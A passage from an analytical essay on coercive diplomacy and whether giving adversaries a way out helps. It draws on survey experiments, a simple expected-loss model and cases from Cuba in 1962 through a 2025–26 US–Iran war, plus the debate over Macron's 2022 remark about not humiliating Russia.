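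Respondents then rated the president's handling of the crisis and its effect on America's reputation. The appendix to *Untying Hands* reports the effects of the extra sentence as coefficients from an ordered logit, a standard method for ratings that run from low to high. The coefficients are easier to read as odds ratios. A ratio of 2 means that the extra sentence doubled the odds of a rating above any chosen point on the scale.

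| Extra sentence | Approval of the president | Effect on America's reputation |
|---|---|---|
| Invader's counterthreat | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Invader's reassurance | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Invader's appeal to non-interference | 2.0 | 1.3 (could be chance) |
| UN objection | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Experts' warning about cost | 1.7 | 1.4 |

If 30 percent of people would have approved without an excuse, an odds ratio of 1.6 would raise that to about 41 percent and an odds ratio of 2 to about 46 percent. These effects are not trivial, but the differences between the messages are small compared with the uncertainty in each estimate, so the experiment does not show which message works best.

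A threat from the invader helped the president about as much as a similar warning from American experts. Voters may be more forgiving when they hear a reason for staying out, whoever gives it. An earlier survey by Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz, which Snyder and Borghard describe, fits this idea. In that survey, audience costs were much smaller when a president could point to new information that made backing down sensible.

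So a target can use an off-ramp against the side that made the threat. In the illustration, the wavering coercer would fight only because backing down would lose it an extra 15 in public support. If the target's reassurance reduced that to 8, backing down would lose the coercer 28, less than the 30 it would lose in a war. It would then back down, and p would fall from two in three to one in three.

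Quek measured how voters judge a president who has already backed down, so the experiment doesn't show whether a message would lead a real president to back down. It also can't show what share of the audience cost the messages removed, because every respondent read that the president had made a threat, and there was no comparison group in which he made none. A real invader would also need its message to reach American voters, who may hear much else about the invader, especially if it is killing civilians and the news is covering it.

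An enemy's assurance deserves suspicion when it arrives just as a coercer is due to carry out a threat, because even a sincere assurance may be meant to get the coercer to break its word. The coercer can leave less room for such offers by stating firmly in advance what it will accept.

### What the target notices

Audience costs can strengthen a threat only if the target knows about them. Snyder and Borghard doubt that foreign leaders pay much attention to another country's domestic politics. According to research they cite, Mao Zedong assumed that criticism in the Indian press was Indian government policy.

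Takei, Moon and Imada (2026), in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, put the question to people in the country being threatened. In October 2025 they recruited 1,404 Americans online and described a dispute over an American military base in 2035. Some read that a foreign country had threatened to remove the base by force unless the United States withdrew it, and others read that the country had made no threat. Half of the scenarios described the foreign country as a democracy and half as a dictatorship. Respondents judged how likely an attack was, then learned that none had come, and said whether they thought the foreign country's people approved of their leader.

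Respondents expected an audience cost. The share who thought the leader's people would approve was 28.6 percentage points lower after an empty threat than after no threat. A threat also raised the share who thought an attack likely, by 21.8 points for the democracy and 23.7 points for the dictatorship. Neither result differed significantly between the democracy and the dictatorship, but the study was too small to rule out a difference of a few points.

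This supports one part of Fearon's argument and weakens another. Ordinary people understand that a leader who backs down may suffer for it, but they don't seem to think democracies are especially able to tie their own hands. That agrees with what Downes and Sechser found in the datasets.

The experiment does not show that audience costs made the threat believable. Respondents might have thought, for many other reasons, that a country that had just threatened to attack was more likely to do so, even if they expected no domestic punishment. The survey also included a question about what the other country's people would think, which a busy leader in a crisis has to consider without prompting. The survey shows that people can make the inference when asked, while Snyder and Borghard's cases suggest that leaders seldom make it.

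### The price of keeping an exit

A state that keeps its own exit open probably loses some credibility, but in most crises the loss seems small. The loss is the difference in credibility between a threat with a loophole, which is the kind most governments make, and a threat the government could not escape. Nobody has measured that difference well. The increase of about 22 points in the survey by Takei and colleagues doesn't measure it, because the survey compares making a threat with saying nothing.

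Keeping an exit can also make a coercer easier to trust. In the running example, the target will accept a concession if it loses less than 40 by doing so. Suppose the president keeps the power to suspend sanctions instead of letting the legislature fix them in law. This might lower p from 0.6 to 0.55, but also lower q from 0.2 to 0.1 because he can now lift the sanctions once the target complies. The limit would then rise to 45, so the threat would work better despite being slightly less frightening.

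The findings also bear on the worry that offering the target a way out will undo a commitment. If threats draw their force mostly from what the coercer can do and how much it cares, the coercer usually hasn't given up its ability to back down, so the offer has no such commitment to undo. An offer that leaves the troops in place and the demand unchanged should not lower p by much. It could do more damage if it gave the coercer's own voters a reason to stop supporting the threat, as Quek found when the excuse came from the enemy.

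The loss could be much larger when a nuclear-armed state promises to defend an ally. Carrying out the threat might destroy the state that made it, and troops cannot always shift the balance enough to make up for that. This problem first led Schelling to the idea of tied hands. A mistake would also be worst in this case, and Reiter's evidence suggests that governments would rather accept some doubt about their promises than build a machine that removes it.

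## What happened in crises where the target was or was not given a way out?

Coercers fail more often than they succeed, even when they are much stronger than their targets. Pauly collects success rates of 18 to 36 percent, but they measure slightly different things. The 18 percent comes from Barry Blechman and Stephen Kaplan's 1978 study of occasions when the United States used its armed forces for political ends without going to war. Alexander George and William Simons got 29 percent in 1994 from two successes in seven detailed cases of American coercion, so one more success would have given them 43 percent. Robert Art's 31 percent comes from a 2003 book about American coercive diplomacy after the Cold War. The 36 percent comes from Sechser's much larger dataset of compellent threats and covers coercers that spent more on their militaries than their targets did. That dataset records partial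 concessions as a possible outcome, and counting them as successes gives a higher rate.

These rates do not show whether off-ramps help, because they do not separate threats that came with an off-ramp from threats that did not. Individual crises are more informative. Pauly finds at least 21 occasions on which states threatened sanctions or force to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and he studies four closely: South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran. Much of the evidence below on Iraq, Libya and Iran is his, and he selected it to develop a theory in which assurance matters a great deal.

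### Cuba, 1962

On 22 October 1962 President Kennedy announced on television that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. He demanded their removal and ordered a naval blockade. The main threat behind the demand was an American invasion of the island, which might have led to nuclear war. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had good reason to believe the threat, since Cuba is close to the United States and far from the Soviet Union. Kennedy's military chiefs were pressing him to attack immediately.

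Khrushchev wrote privately on 26 October that he would remove the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. The next day he publicly asked the United States to remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey as well. Kennedy's reply offered the promise but did not mention the Jupiters. That evening his brother Robert told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the United States would remove them too, as long as the Soviets kept this secret. Khrushchev announced the withdrawal on 28 October, and the United States removed the Jupiters about six months later.

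For twenty-five years Kennedy's officials refused to admit the trade. The public version was a contest of nerves. Secretary of State Dean Rusk described the two sides as "eyeball to eyeball" and said the Soviets blinked.

Kennedy had offered Khrushchev two exits. He gave an assurance that the United States would not invade Cuba, and he offered to remove the Jupiter missiles from Turkey as an inducement. In *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, Pauly argues that the assurance mattered more. He relies on Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali, who found in Russian archives that Khrushchev was preparing to ask his colleagues to accept Kennedy's letter without the missile trade. The political scientist Robert Jervis also thought the trade was unnecessary.

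That evidence counts against the inducement, but it doesn't show that the assurance worked without the threat. A promise not to invade matters only to a government that fears an invasion. The promise probably lowered c, the cost of conceding, as well as q, the chance of punishment after compliance. Khrushchev could tell his own side that he had sent the missiles to protect Cuba and that Cuba was now safe. The secret trade couldn't help him this way because he couldn't mention it.

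Khrushchev increased his demands on 27 October, before Kennedy had answered his first letter. Kennedy's offers therefore cannot have caused the increase, even though it fits what critics of off-ramps would expect of a target that sensed weakness. Khrushchev accepted within a day of receiving both offers. Keeping the trade secret also stopped other governments and American voters from drawing conclusions about Kennedy's resolve.

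In a speech at American University in June 1963, Kennedy warned nuclear powers against confrontations that force an adversary to choose between a humiliating retreat and a nuclear war. He seems to have meant that a severe threat should leave the adversary a tolerable way to comply, though people often quote the warning as advice to be conciliatory. He had made a very severe threat himself eight months earlier, and he mentioned defending vital interests in the same sentence as the warning.

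### Iraq, 2002–03

Iraq faced an equally believable threat but received much less assurance. After the Gulf War of 1991, the United Nations required Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programs and kept sanctions in place to make it comply. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage* summarises recordings of Saddam Hussein's meetings with his advisers, which show that he tried never to reveal more than he thought his opponents already knew. Later in the 1990s he stopped making concessions because he had decided that no amount of compliance would end the sanctions. His suspicion was reasonable, given that in 1998 the US Congress passed a law that made removing him from power official American policy.

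South Africa's apartheid government had refused to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1970s and 1980s for much the same reason. It believed the sanctions over apartheid would continue whatever it did about nuclear weapons.

The threat to Iraq became far more serious in 2002, and it helped get weapons inspectors back into the country after the UN Security Council gave Iraq a final opportunity to disarm that November. Letting inspectors in was fairly easy for Iraq, but proving that it had disarmed was much harder, because it had destroyed its stocks years earlier and had little left to hand over. A target in that position can comply with a demand to disarm and still appear to be hiding weapons.

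On 17 March 2003 President George W. Bush gave Saddam and his sons 48 hours to leave the country. He was offering them refuge, but with an army already at the border and no time to negotiate guarantees. Shortly before the invasion, Iraqi officials told visitors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectors, that war was coming and "nothing you or we can do will stop it". In other words, they thought p and q were both close to 1, which left Iraq no reason to concede anything.

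The officials may have been right. Pauly cites Ahsan Butt's argument that the United States invaded Iraq partly to show others its strength. If so, no concession on weapons would have been enough. A coercer that hopes for a refusal can easily design an exit that the target won't take. Bush had already used an ultimatum this way in 2001, when he told the Taliban government of Afghanistan to hand over Osama bin Laden or share his fate. He later explained that the Taliban's public defiance would strengthen the case for a strike.

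Some evidence suggests instead that Saddam defied the United States because he underestimated the chance of an invasion. After the war, captured Iraqi officials told American interviewers that he had not expected a full invasion and had hoped France and Russia would prevent one. He also wanted Iran to think he might still have dangerous weapons, which gave him a reason not to confess fully. These accounts are compatible with a shortage of assurance, since a ruler can hope to avoid a war that his officials think is unavoidable. But they make it harder to conclude that a better way out would have prevented the war.

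The case says very little about whether an offer makes a coercer look weak, because the United States offered so little.

### Libya, 2003 and 2011

Libya seems to fit Pauly's theory better than Iraq does. The United States and Britain wanted Muammar Gaddafi to give up his nuclear and chemical weapons programs, and the invasion of Iraq showed him what might happen if he refused. The invasion made him more interested in a deal, but it also made him suspect that the two governments would disarm him and then attack.

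American and British negotiators spent many months addressing that suspicion, which another threat could not have removed. They kept people likely to derail the talks out of them and privately showed the Libyans how much they already knew. Their governments had penetrated the network of A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani scientist who sold nuclear technology to Libya and other customers. In October 2003 they also had a ship stopped on its way to Libya with parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Gaddafi's government renounced the programs on 19 December.

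The timing fits the inequality. Suppose that just after Baghdad fell Gaddafi put p at 0.8 and q at 0.6, with D at 100 and c at 30. The right side is then 20, below c, so he refuses even though the threat is at its peak. By December the United States faced a growing insurgency in Iraq, and p might have fallen to 0.6. If the negotiators had meanwhile brought q down to 0.2, the right side would be 40, above c, and he would accept. The numbers are invented, but they show how a target can give in to a weaker threat after resisting a stronger one.

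The assurance does not appear to have made the coercers look irresolute. Gaddafi learned from the secret intelligence he was shown that a confession would reveal little and that hiding the programs had failed. Showing it to him lowered q without lowering p, which few gestures do as well.

The deal has simpler explanations, however. The programs were far from producing a nuclear bomb, so Gaddafi gave up less than most governments seeking nuclear weapons would have to. Nobody asked him to leave office. He had also been trying since the 1990s to escape sanctions and repair relations with Western governments, so the prospect of trade may have mattered as much as the fear of invasion.

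After an uprising began in Libya in 2011, the American diplomat William Burns telephoned Musa Kusa, with whom he had once negotiated, and warned him that violent repression would not end well. Kusa sighed and said, "I know." The United States, Britain and their allies began bombing that March, and rebels killed Gaddafi in October.

Pauly treats the intervention as a breach of the assurance Gaddafi received in 2003. One could object that the bargain had held for more than seven years and that the new dispute was over his treatment of his own people. But another ruler considering a similar bargain would probably take little comfort from that distinction, because Gaddafi gave up his weapons programs and the same governments later helped to overthrow him.

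North Korea has cited Libya as a reason not to disarm. In May 2018 John Bolton, then Trump's national security adviser, proposed the "Libya model" for North Korea's disarmament. North Korean state media replied that the United States had "coaxed" Libya into disarming and then "swallowed it up by force". A party newspaper called compromise with imperialists "essentially a death sentence". These statements are convenient for a government that wants to keep its weapons. North Korea also tested its first nuclear device in 2006, when Gaddafi was still in power, so his fall cannot explain why it wanted the bomb. It may help explain why North Korea has been so hard to persuade to disarm since. Iran, however, accepted limits on its nuclear program less than four years after Gaddafi's death. Pauly takes this as evidence that other forms of assurance can overcome a coercer's bad record.

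### Iran's two bargains, 2003 and 2015

Iran first backed down in 2003, soon after the United States had invaded its neighbours Afghanistan and Iraq. Its leaders halted their organised work on a nuclear weapon, and in October they agreed with Britain, France and Germany to suspend uranium enrichment. The strongest threat came from the United States, but the Europeans offered the way out. Iran gave up less than it appeared to, since it kept its equipment and scientists, and it resumed enrichment in 2006.

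The 2015 nuclear deal went further. Iran accepted inspections and limits on its program, and the other governments lifted many of their sanctions. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage* connects the deal to three changes on the coercers' side. The Obama administration separated its nuclear demands, and the sanctions attached to them, from its complaints about Iran's missiles and foreign policy. Congress passed a law limiting its own power over sanctions relief. Israel, which might have attacked on its own, decided not to at that time. Pauly also compares documents from Iran's secret nuclear archive with IAEA reports and finds that outsiders already knew much about Iran's past weapons work, so a deal was unlikely to incriminate Iran much further.

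Critics of the nuclear deal with Iran can point out that Iran had held out for the right to enrich uranium and got it, so it may have learned that waiting works. Sanctions had also become much harsher by 2012, and Iranian voters elected a more conciliatory president in 2013. Because the pressure and the assurances both increased before Iran agreed, the case can be used to argue for the effect of either one.

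Trump withdrew from the deal in May 2018 and reimposed the sanctions, although inspectors had reported that Iran was keeping to its limits. This gave Iran strong reason to raise its estimate of q. It had complied, and the sanctions returned anyway because American voters had elected a different president, which no Iranian concession could have prevented. Iran later exceeded the limits and began enriching uranium to 60 percent, close to the level needed for a weapon.

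### Attacks during negotiations

In the spring of 2025 Trump gave Iran 60 days to reach a new agreement. Israel attacked on the 61st day, 13 June, two days before the next planned round of talks between the United States and Iran, and the United States then bombed Iranian nuclear sites. The timing could support either an American claim that Trump had kept to his deadline or an Iranian claim that he had used the talks as cover. Iran had recently told the IAEA about an enrichment facility at Isfahan, and inspectors were about to visit it when the attack began, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026). Afterwards Iran shut the inspectors out of the bombed sites.

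The pattern repeated in 2026. Trump's envoys Steve Witkoff and Jared Kushner met Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, in Geneva on 26 February for a third round of talks. American and Israeli strikes began less than 48 hours later (Davenport 2026, *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Talks With Iran*). The strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, and both attacking governments called for new leadership in Tehran (Commons Library, *Iran in 2026*). On 6 March Trump wrote that he would accept only "unconditional surrender", which left the regime little to gain by conceding.

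Iran attacked Israel and American bases, and it closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's oil and liquefied natural gas had passed. This made Iran a coercer as well as a target, because it could offer to stop hurting the world economy in return for an end to the war.

### Five deadlines in a month

Reopening the strait became the main American demand. Chang (2026), in *Iran war*, lists the deadlines that Trump attached to it:

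| Date set | Deadline | What Trump did |
|---|---|---|
| 21 March | 48 hours to reopen the strait, or the United States would destroy Iran's power plants | Postponed the strikes on 23 March, citing "productive conversations" |
| 23 March | Five more days | Extended the pause on 26 March, citing talks |
| 26 March | 6 April, 8 p.m. | Moved the deadline by a day on 5 April |
| 5 April | 7 April, 8 p.m. | Suspended the bombing for two weeks, hours before the deadline |
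| 7 April | The end of the two-week ceasefire | Extended the ceasefire on 21 April, with no end date |

The threats became more extreme. On 7 April Trump wrote that a "whole civilization will die tonight" if Iran did not comply, and Iran responded by breaking off the ceasefire talks. On 20 April he called another extension "highly unlikely", but granted one the next day.

Trump granted these extensions even though Iran had defied him by not reopening the strait, so they were a way out for the coercer rather than the target. Iran's government presented them that way too. After the first postponement, Iranian state television displayed a caption saying that the US president had backed down after Iran's firm warning, according to Global News' *U.S. will hold off strikes on Iran's power plants for 5 days* (2026).

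A television caption is propaganda and does not prove that Iran's leaders thought Trump was bluffing. Iran was under heavy bombardment throughout these weeks, so Trump was threatening more damage in a war that had already begun. Fortune (2026) reports that airstrikes hit two bridges and a train station before the 7 April deadline, and that the United States struck military targets on Kharg Island, the centre of Iran's oil exports. The ceasefire came only after Trump's worst threat, which his defenders could cite in its favour. But he had made the ceasefire conditional on opening the strait, and two days later ships still could not pass freely.

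The ceasefire followed mediation by Pakistan and a ten-point plan from Iran, which Trump called a workable basis for talks. Iran had rejected a 45-day truce because it wanted a permanent end to the war. One would expect this from a government that mainly fears another attack, because a truce would have given it a pause and given the enemy a chance to prepare, without lowering q by much.

The two years gave Iran little reason to think that its own behaviour would decide whether it was punished. It kept the 2015 bargain, and the sanctions returned. Two large attacks came while it was negotiating. When it refused to open the strait, it got extensions and then a ceasefire. American officials would say that Iran was defying them all along, because it negotiated without accepting their terms. But if Iran's leaders thought they were about as likely to be punished if they complied as if they defied,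 even a much larger threat would have had little effect.

### The June memorandum

After face-to-face talks in Islamabad failed in April, the United States blockaded Iran's ports. The United States finally offered Iran something like a full set of ways out in a memorandum that the two presidents signed on 17 June. Davenport (2026) describes its terms in *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks*. Both countries declared a permanent end to military operations and promised not to use or threaten force against each other. Iran repeated that it would never build nuclear weapons and agreed, at a minimum, to dilute its enriched uranium under IAEA supervision. The United States agreed to end its sanctions, and the memorandum also provided for a fund to rebuild Iran. Negotiators had 60 days to settle the details.

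The assurance was broad, but parts of it were easy to reverse. According to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026), American officials described a draft that would waive the sanctions without permanently ending them. The first licence for Iranian oil sales ran only until 21 August. Trump threatened to resume attacks if the talks failed, which appeared to break the promise not to threaten force. Israel, a potential spoiler with its own air force, said the memorandum did not bind it and kept its troops in southern Lebanon.

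The United States and Iran also disagreed about who should make concessions first. According to RUSI's *The Peace That Was Not One*, the United States wanted Iran to commit first on inspections, nuclear limits and shipping, while Iran wanted sanctions relief and access to its frozen money first. Each side's concession would have weakened its bargaining position for the rest of the negotiation. Iran would have lost its best means of hurting the United States by letting ships pass freely, and the United States would have lost much of its leverage over Iran by lifting its blockade. A short deadline does little to help when both governments have this worry.

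The truce lasted about two weeks. The United States blamed Iran for drone attacks on two ships in the strait and retaliated, though negotiators met again in Doha within days. In July Trump said the ceasefire was over, but the talks continued. The Straits Times' *US seeks free Strait of Hormuz access from Iran* (2026) reports that the United States now wanted toll-free passage through the strait and a public Iranian pledge not to attack ships. The United States restored the blockade in mid-July.

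The 60 days ended on 17 August without an extension. According to The Algemeiner's *Trump Says No Talks Planned With Iran*, Iran's chief negotiator, Mohammad Qalibaf, said the strait would reopen only if the United States lifted the blockade and the oil sanctions, released Iran's frozen assets, and ended its threats and military operations. Gulf News' *US leader rejects return to Iran Strait deal, eyes economic pressure* reports that the Trump administration told the mediators it would not go back to the June terms. The administration turned to further economic sanctions instead.

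### The stalemate since September

In September Iran proposed its own way out. Araghchi met Witkoff and outlined a seven-day plan to reopen the strait, end the fighting across the region and move straight to nuclear talks. Trump reportedly rejected the plan within hours of Iran's announcement (AFP, *Trump rejects Iran's 7-day ceasefire plan to reopen Strait of Hormuz*, 2026). It was largely a faster version of the June agreement. *Iran offers seven-day peace plan to reopen Strait of Hormuz* (Ben Ari, 2026) reports that the United States was reluctant to give up the leverage of its blockade, and that Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates were urging it not to make concessions.

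Trump then said that the United States would not attack Iran again before the November midterm elections, according to the Arms Control Association's *Country Resources*. This assurance was unconditional. It lowered p almost to zero for a few weeks, and Iran learned nothing from it about what would happen if it conceded. At about the same time, Iran called the latest American reply to its proposal "inadequate".

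Trump's party did badly in the elections, and Vice President JD Vance blamed the war. Vance had written to Mohsen Rezaei, who runs Iran's Supreme National Security Council, to suggest direct talks between the two governments. According to the Arms Control Association, Rezaei called the proposal a sign of the "Iranian nation's strength and victory". Araghchi said Iran saw no need for a meeting at that stage.

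Rezaei's remark is the clearest sign in any of these cases that a target took an offer as weakness. But he may have concluded that the United States was weak because the war was unpopular there, which Iran could see without the offer. He may also have been preparing Iranians for negotiations by describing them as a triumph, as one would expect from a leader with a face-saving way out.

American signals remained inconsistent. On 4 November Trump said that he would bomb Iran again because it was "the only answer". A few days later, according to Salem (2026) in *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge*, he gave his clearest indication so far that diplomacy could prevent another major round of fighting. On 12 November he said that the United States did not need a deal, because "we've got their money" and "we've got their Strait", and he told Vance to work on crime and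 corruption in American cities.

By 6 December 2026 the two governments had no agreement and no date for talks. Araghchi said Iran did not trust the United States but had never left the negotiating table, according to Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026). He said the Americans could earn Iran's trust by meeting seven Iranian demands or by taking smaller steps that would allow discussion of those demands. He added that Iran was also ready for another war. The plan to reopen the strait was still on offer.

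Iran still has its enriched uranium. The IAEA reported on 13 November that vehicles were regularly moving near the tunnels at Isfahan where it thinks Iran stores the material, and asked for access as soon as possible. The bombing did a lot of damage but did not secure the concession the United States most wanted, and inspectors now know less about the stockpile than before June 2025.

### How far the cases can settle the question

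Coercers choose when to offer an exit, so a simple comparison of crises with and without exits can mislead. Suppose that the coercer's task is easy in 50 crises and hard in another 50. Without an exit, threats succeed in 60 percent of the easy crises and 10 percent of the hard ones, and an exit adds 20 percentage points in both. Coercers see less need for an exit when the task is easy, so they offer exits in 10 of the easy crises and 40 of the hard ones. Threats with exits then succeed in 20 of 50 crises and threats without them in 25 of 50, which makes exits look harmful even though they raise the success rate in both easy and hard crises.

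The comparison can also make exits look more effective than they are, because offers often follow strong threats. Suppose that in the same 100 crises exits make no difference, and coercers offer them in 40 of the easy crises and 10 of the hard ones. Threats with exits would then succeed 25 times out of 50, and threats without them 10 times out of 50. Cuba and Libya could be examples, because in both the exit came after the target had seen very good evidence that the coercer might attack.

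Pauly tries to avoid the problem by following each country over time and asking what changed just before it conceded. This comparison is better because the country and often the leader stay the same. But things besides the assurances can change too, as when sanctions on Iran became harsher before 2015. The demand may also vary. Libya faced a narrower demand in 2003 than Iraq did that March, and Sechser's theory would predict more success for the smaller demand even if the assurances had been identical.

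The quality of the records also varies. Historians can read what Khrushchev said to his colleagues and listen to Saddam talking to his advisers. Accounts of the Libyan talks depend more on the negotiators, who tend to think that negotiation decided the outcome. The evidence on Iran in 2026 is mostly public statements by politicians who were also addressing domestic audiences.

Some ways out also stay secret for a long time. In the 1970s, anyone classifying the Cuban missile crisis from what American officials had admitted would have recorded a threat and a promise not to invade, but missed the missile trade. Mediators from Pakistan, Qatar and Oman carried messages between the United States and Iran for much of 2026 but have published few of them.

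## Should Western governments have avoided humiliating Russia in 2022?

Western governments gained nothing by humiliating Russia for its own sake in 2022, but publicly promising not to was probably a mistake. Pride does not seem to have been the main reason the Russian army stayed in Ukraine, and the promise left open what Russia would have to give up.

Russia launched its full-scale invasion on 24 February. Ukraine fought to push the invaders out, and the governments backing it sent weapons and imposed sanctions. This response combined compellence with what Biddle calls brute force. Sanctions can end an occupation only if the occupier decides to leave, but an army can recapture a town without the occupier's consent. People who wanted to offer Vladimir Putin a way out mostly assumed that the war would end when he agreed to end it, while many of their opponents hoped to end it without his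 agreement.

### What Macron said

In a speech in Strasbourg on 9 May 2022, Emmanuel Macron promised to support Ukraine and said that it alone would define the conditions for negotiating with Russia. He added that once peace returned, Europeans must "never give in to the temptation of humiliation, nor the spirit of revenge" (Élysée, *Address by the President of the Republic*, 2022, official English text).

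Macron told reporters that Ukraine and Russia would have to negotiate without excluding or humiliating each other. Reuters' *Let's not make same mistakes as past once Ukraine-Russia conflict ends-Macron* (2022) described this as a warning about both sides, but the headline of Pitchers's Euronews report, *Macron warns against humiliating Russia over war in Ukraine* (2022), mentioned only the humiliation of Russia.

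In early June Macron told French regional newspapers that "we must not humiliate Russia", so that diplomats could build an "exit ramp" on the day the fighting stopped. He also wanted France to mediate. Ukraine's foreign minister, Dmytro Kuleba, replied on Twitter that such calls "can only humiliate France and every other country that would call for it", Cyprus Mail reported. He wrote that Russia was humiliating itself and that everyone would do better to work out how to put it in its place.

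Kuleba answered as if Macron had been talking about the war, but Macron had mentioned the day the fighting stopped. Macron's sentence can be read both ways. The exit ramp comes after the fighting, but the restraint meant to make it possible has to begin at once, so a Ukrainian could reasonably wonder whether a successful counterattack would count as humiliating Russia.

According to B2's *Ne pas humilier la Russie* (2022), journalists who asked Macron to explain the remark got no answer for ten days. On 15 June, in Romania, he said that Russia was the aggressor and that the war should end either in a Ukrainian military victory or in talks after a ceasefire. In B2's view, this was when he first applied the remark to the post-war period rather than to the war itself. That seems unfair, since he had spoken in May of the return of peace, and in the interview itself of the end of the fighting.

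Macron's critics also judged him by his record. He had telephoned Putin dozens of times and had not yet visited Kyiv. *Macron's France Struggles to Chart Course in Russia's War on Ukraine* (Bugriy, 2022) notes that by 10 May France had publicly pledged $0.19 billion in military aid, less than Latvia or Estonia, although French howitzers were soon destroying Russian artillery in the Donbas. President Volodymyr Zelensky had already complained in mid-May about leaders who wanted him to sacrifice some of Ukraine's sovereignty so that Putin could save face. Some feared that France and Germany wanted Ukraine to give up land, but *Macron draws new wave of criticism over Russia comments* points out that neither government had said so publicly.

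### Why some people wanted a way out for Putin

In April 2022, McTague wrote in *Putin Needs an Off-Ramp* that the world was closer to nuclear war than at any time since the Cuban missile crisis. He thought the new crisis was in some ways harder to control, because a war was already under way over territory that Ukraine needed for its survival. Kennedy had expressed the same worry in 1963, when he warned about humiliating a nuclear power.

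In the running example, a larger threat can lead the target to escalate if it has that option besides complying and defying. With D at 100, p at 0.6, q at 0.2 and c at 50, the target expects to lose 60 by defying and 70 by complying. Suppose it would expect to lose 65 by escalating. It then defies, because that loses the least. If the coercer raises the threatened damage to 150, the expected loss rises to 90 for defying and 80 for complying but stays at 65 for escalating. The target would comply if it could only comply or defy, but instead it escalates. With the threat still at 150, an off-ramp that cuts c to 30 would lower the expected loss from complying to 60, and the target would concede.

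In this example, the off-ramp becomes more valuable as the pressure grows. But the coercer could instead make escalation more damaging for the target. If escalating meant losing 95, the target would concede without any off-ramp. Applebaum (2022), in *Defeating Putin Is the Only Route to Peace in Ukraine*, argued that using nuclear weapons would already be this damaging for Russia. She thought it would achieve nothing militarily and would destroy Russia's relations with India and China.

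Macron himself was thinking about the longer term. He cited the Treaty of Versailles, whose harsh terms for Germany in 1919 some historians blame for the rise of the Nazis. Alexander Lanoszka replied in *L'interprétation erronée de l'histoire par Macron est contre-productive* (Le Rubicon, 2022) that this reflects a very problematic understanding of what caused Nazism. The comparison is also loose, because Germany had lost its war and had to accept the victors' terms, whereas nobody in 2022 expected to dictate terms in Moscow.

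Research on status offers Macron some better support. *Il ne faut pas humilier la Russie* (Schmitt, 2022) summarises work by Joslyn Barnhart, who found that states, especially great powers, were much more likely to take actions such as attacking a weaker state after a humiliation. France, for example, invaded Tunisia in 1881 after losing to Prussia in 1870. A humiliated Russia might therefore be dangerous to its neighbours for years. But Barnhart defines humiliation as a state's failure to live up to its international image. By that definition, the retreat from Kyiv had already humiliated Russia, and tactful French statements could not undo that. Schmitt remarks, a little mischievously, that the same research is a reason not to humiliate Ukraine.

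Schmitt mainly objects that Macron never explained why sparing Russia humiliation would make diplomacy succeed. Pauly's account of assurance suggests an explanation, because a promise about how Russia will be treated after the war can affect its decisions during the war. But Macron's promise was a poor assurance because he said nothing definite about sanctions, prosecutions or Russia's borders, and France could not speak for Ukraine or the United States on any of them.

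Frédéric Charillon gave a fuller account of French thinking in RUSI's *'But at the Same Time…'*. According to him, Macron's office believed that talking to Moscow reduced the risk of misunderstandings and escalation, and that negotiations could succeed only if everyone involved had a way out. Russia would still be a nuclear power at Europe's edge however long the war lasted. French officials pointed to the Cuban missile crisis, when the two sides kept talking while standing firm. France also held the rotating presidency of the EU, so it had to consider members such as Hungary that wanted a softer line. Charillon thought the French position was fairly close to the American one, since President Biden also backed Ukraine while refusing to fight Russia.

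This is a reasonable defence of diplomacy, but it doesn't require anyone to announce that Russia must not be humiliated. Kennedy kept his most sensitive offer to Khrushchev secret.

Henry Kissinger is often grouped with Macron, but his argument was different. In the transcript of his Davos talk that May, the World Economic Forum's *Kissinger* (2022), he never mentions humiliation. He wanted negotiations to begin within two months, and he worried that the war might drive Russia into a permanent alliance with China. "Ideally," he said, the dividing line should return to the "status quo ante". The transcript is garbled at this point, but he probably meant the line before February 2022, when Russia already held Crimea and part of the Donbas. The Washington Examiner's *Kissinger* reported this as a call for Ukraine to give up territory. That is accurate in the sense that Ukraine would not have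 regained its pre-2014 borders, but Russia would also have had to hand back everything it had seized since February, which is a large concession to ask for in return for an off-ramp.

### Why critics rejected it

Jack Watling made the most practical objection in RUSI's *Macron Must Avoid the Immolation of French Influence*. Only Putin can say what humiliates him, so if Western governments promise not to humiliate him, he can reject any proposal, or demand a better one, by calling it humiliating. Watling also thought that Macron was making concessions before talks had begun and getting nothing from Moscow in return, which would teach Putin to keep asking. He did not object to working out possible compromises in private.

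This is a strong argument against Macron's wording but a much weaker one against off-ramps in general. An offer to lift specific sanctions once Russian troops leave a specific region doesn't depend on anyone's feelings, and both sides can check whether the troops have left.

Three days after the interview, the political analyst Ian Bremmer said in *Macron's speech weakens the West's unity against Putin* that Macron's remark implied Ukraine's supporters were not holding together, so Putin would see more reason to hang on. Putin might take the rest of the Donbas, annex it, declare victory and wait for Western governments to tire of the war. Bremmer added that German officials privately agreed with the French and would accept pressing Ukraine to give up more land if this ended the war soon.

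Some evidence suggests that Moscow noticed Macron's remark. Bugriy reports that RIA Novosti, a Russian state news agency, took it to mean that Western governments knew Russia would win. As with the Iranian television caption, this is propaganda, and it doesn't show that Putin changed any decision. Only a week earlier, Russian officials had been accusing France of encouraging neo-Nazis in Ukraine. Bremmer also listed several other signs of disunity that Putin could see, including Hungarian resistance to sanctions and American complaints about a $40 billion bill. Macron's remark probably added only a little to the impression of disunity.

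Applebaum disputed three assumptions behind proposals for an off-ramp: that Putin was looking for one, that Russia would keep an agreement, and that a Ukrainian government could trade land for peace and survive. She saw no sign that Putin wanted to stop, and thought he might well believe he could win a long war. He had already broken a personal promise to Macron not to invade. She wanted Russia defeated badly enough to convince Putin, his officials and eventually the Russian public that the war had been a terrible mistake.

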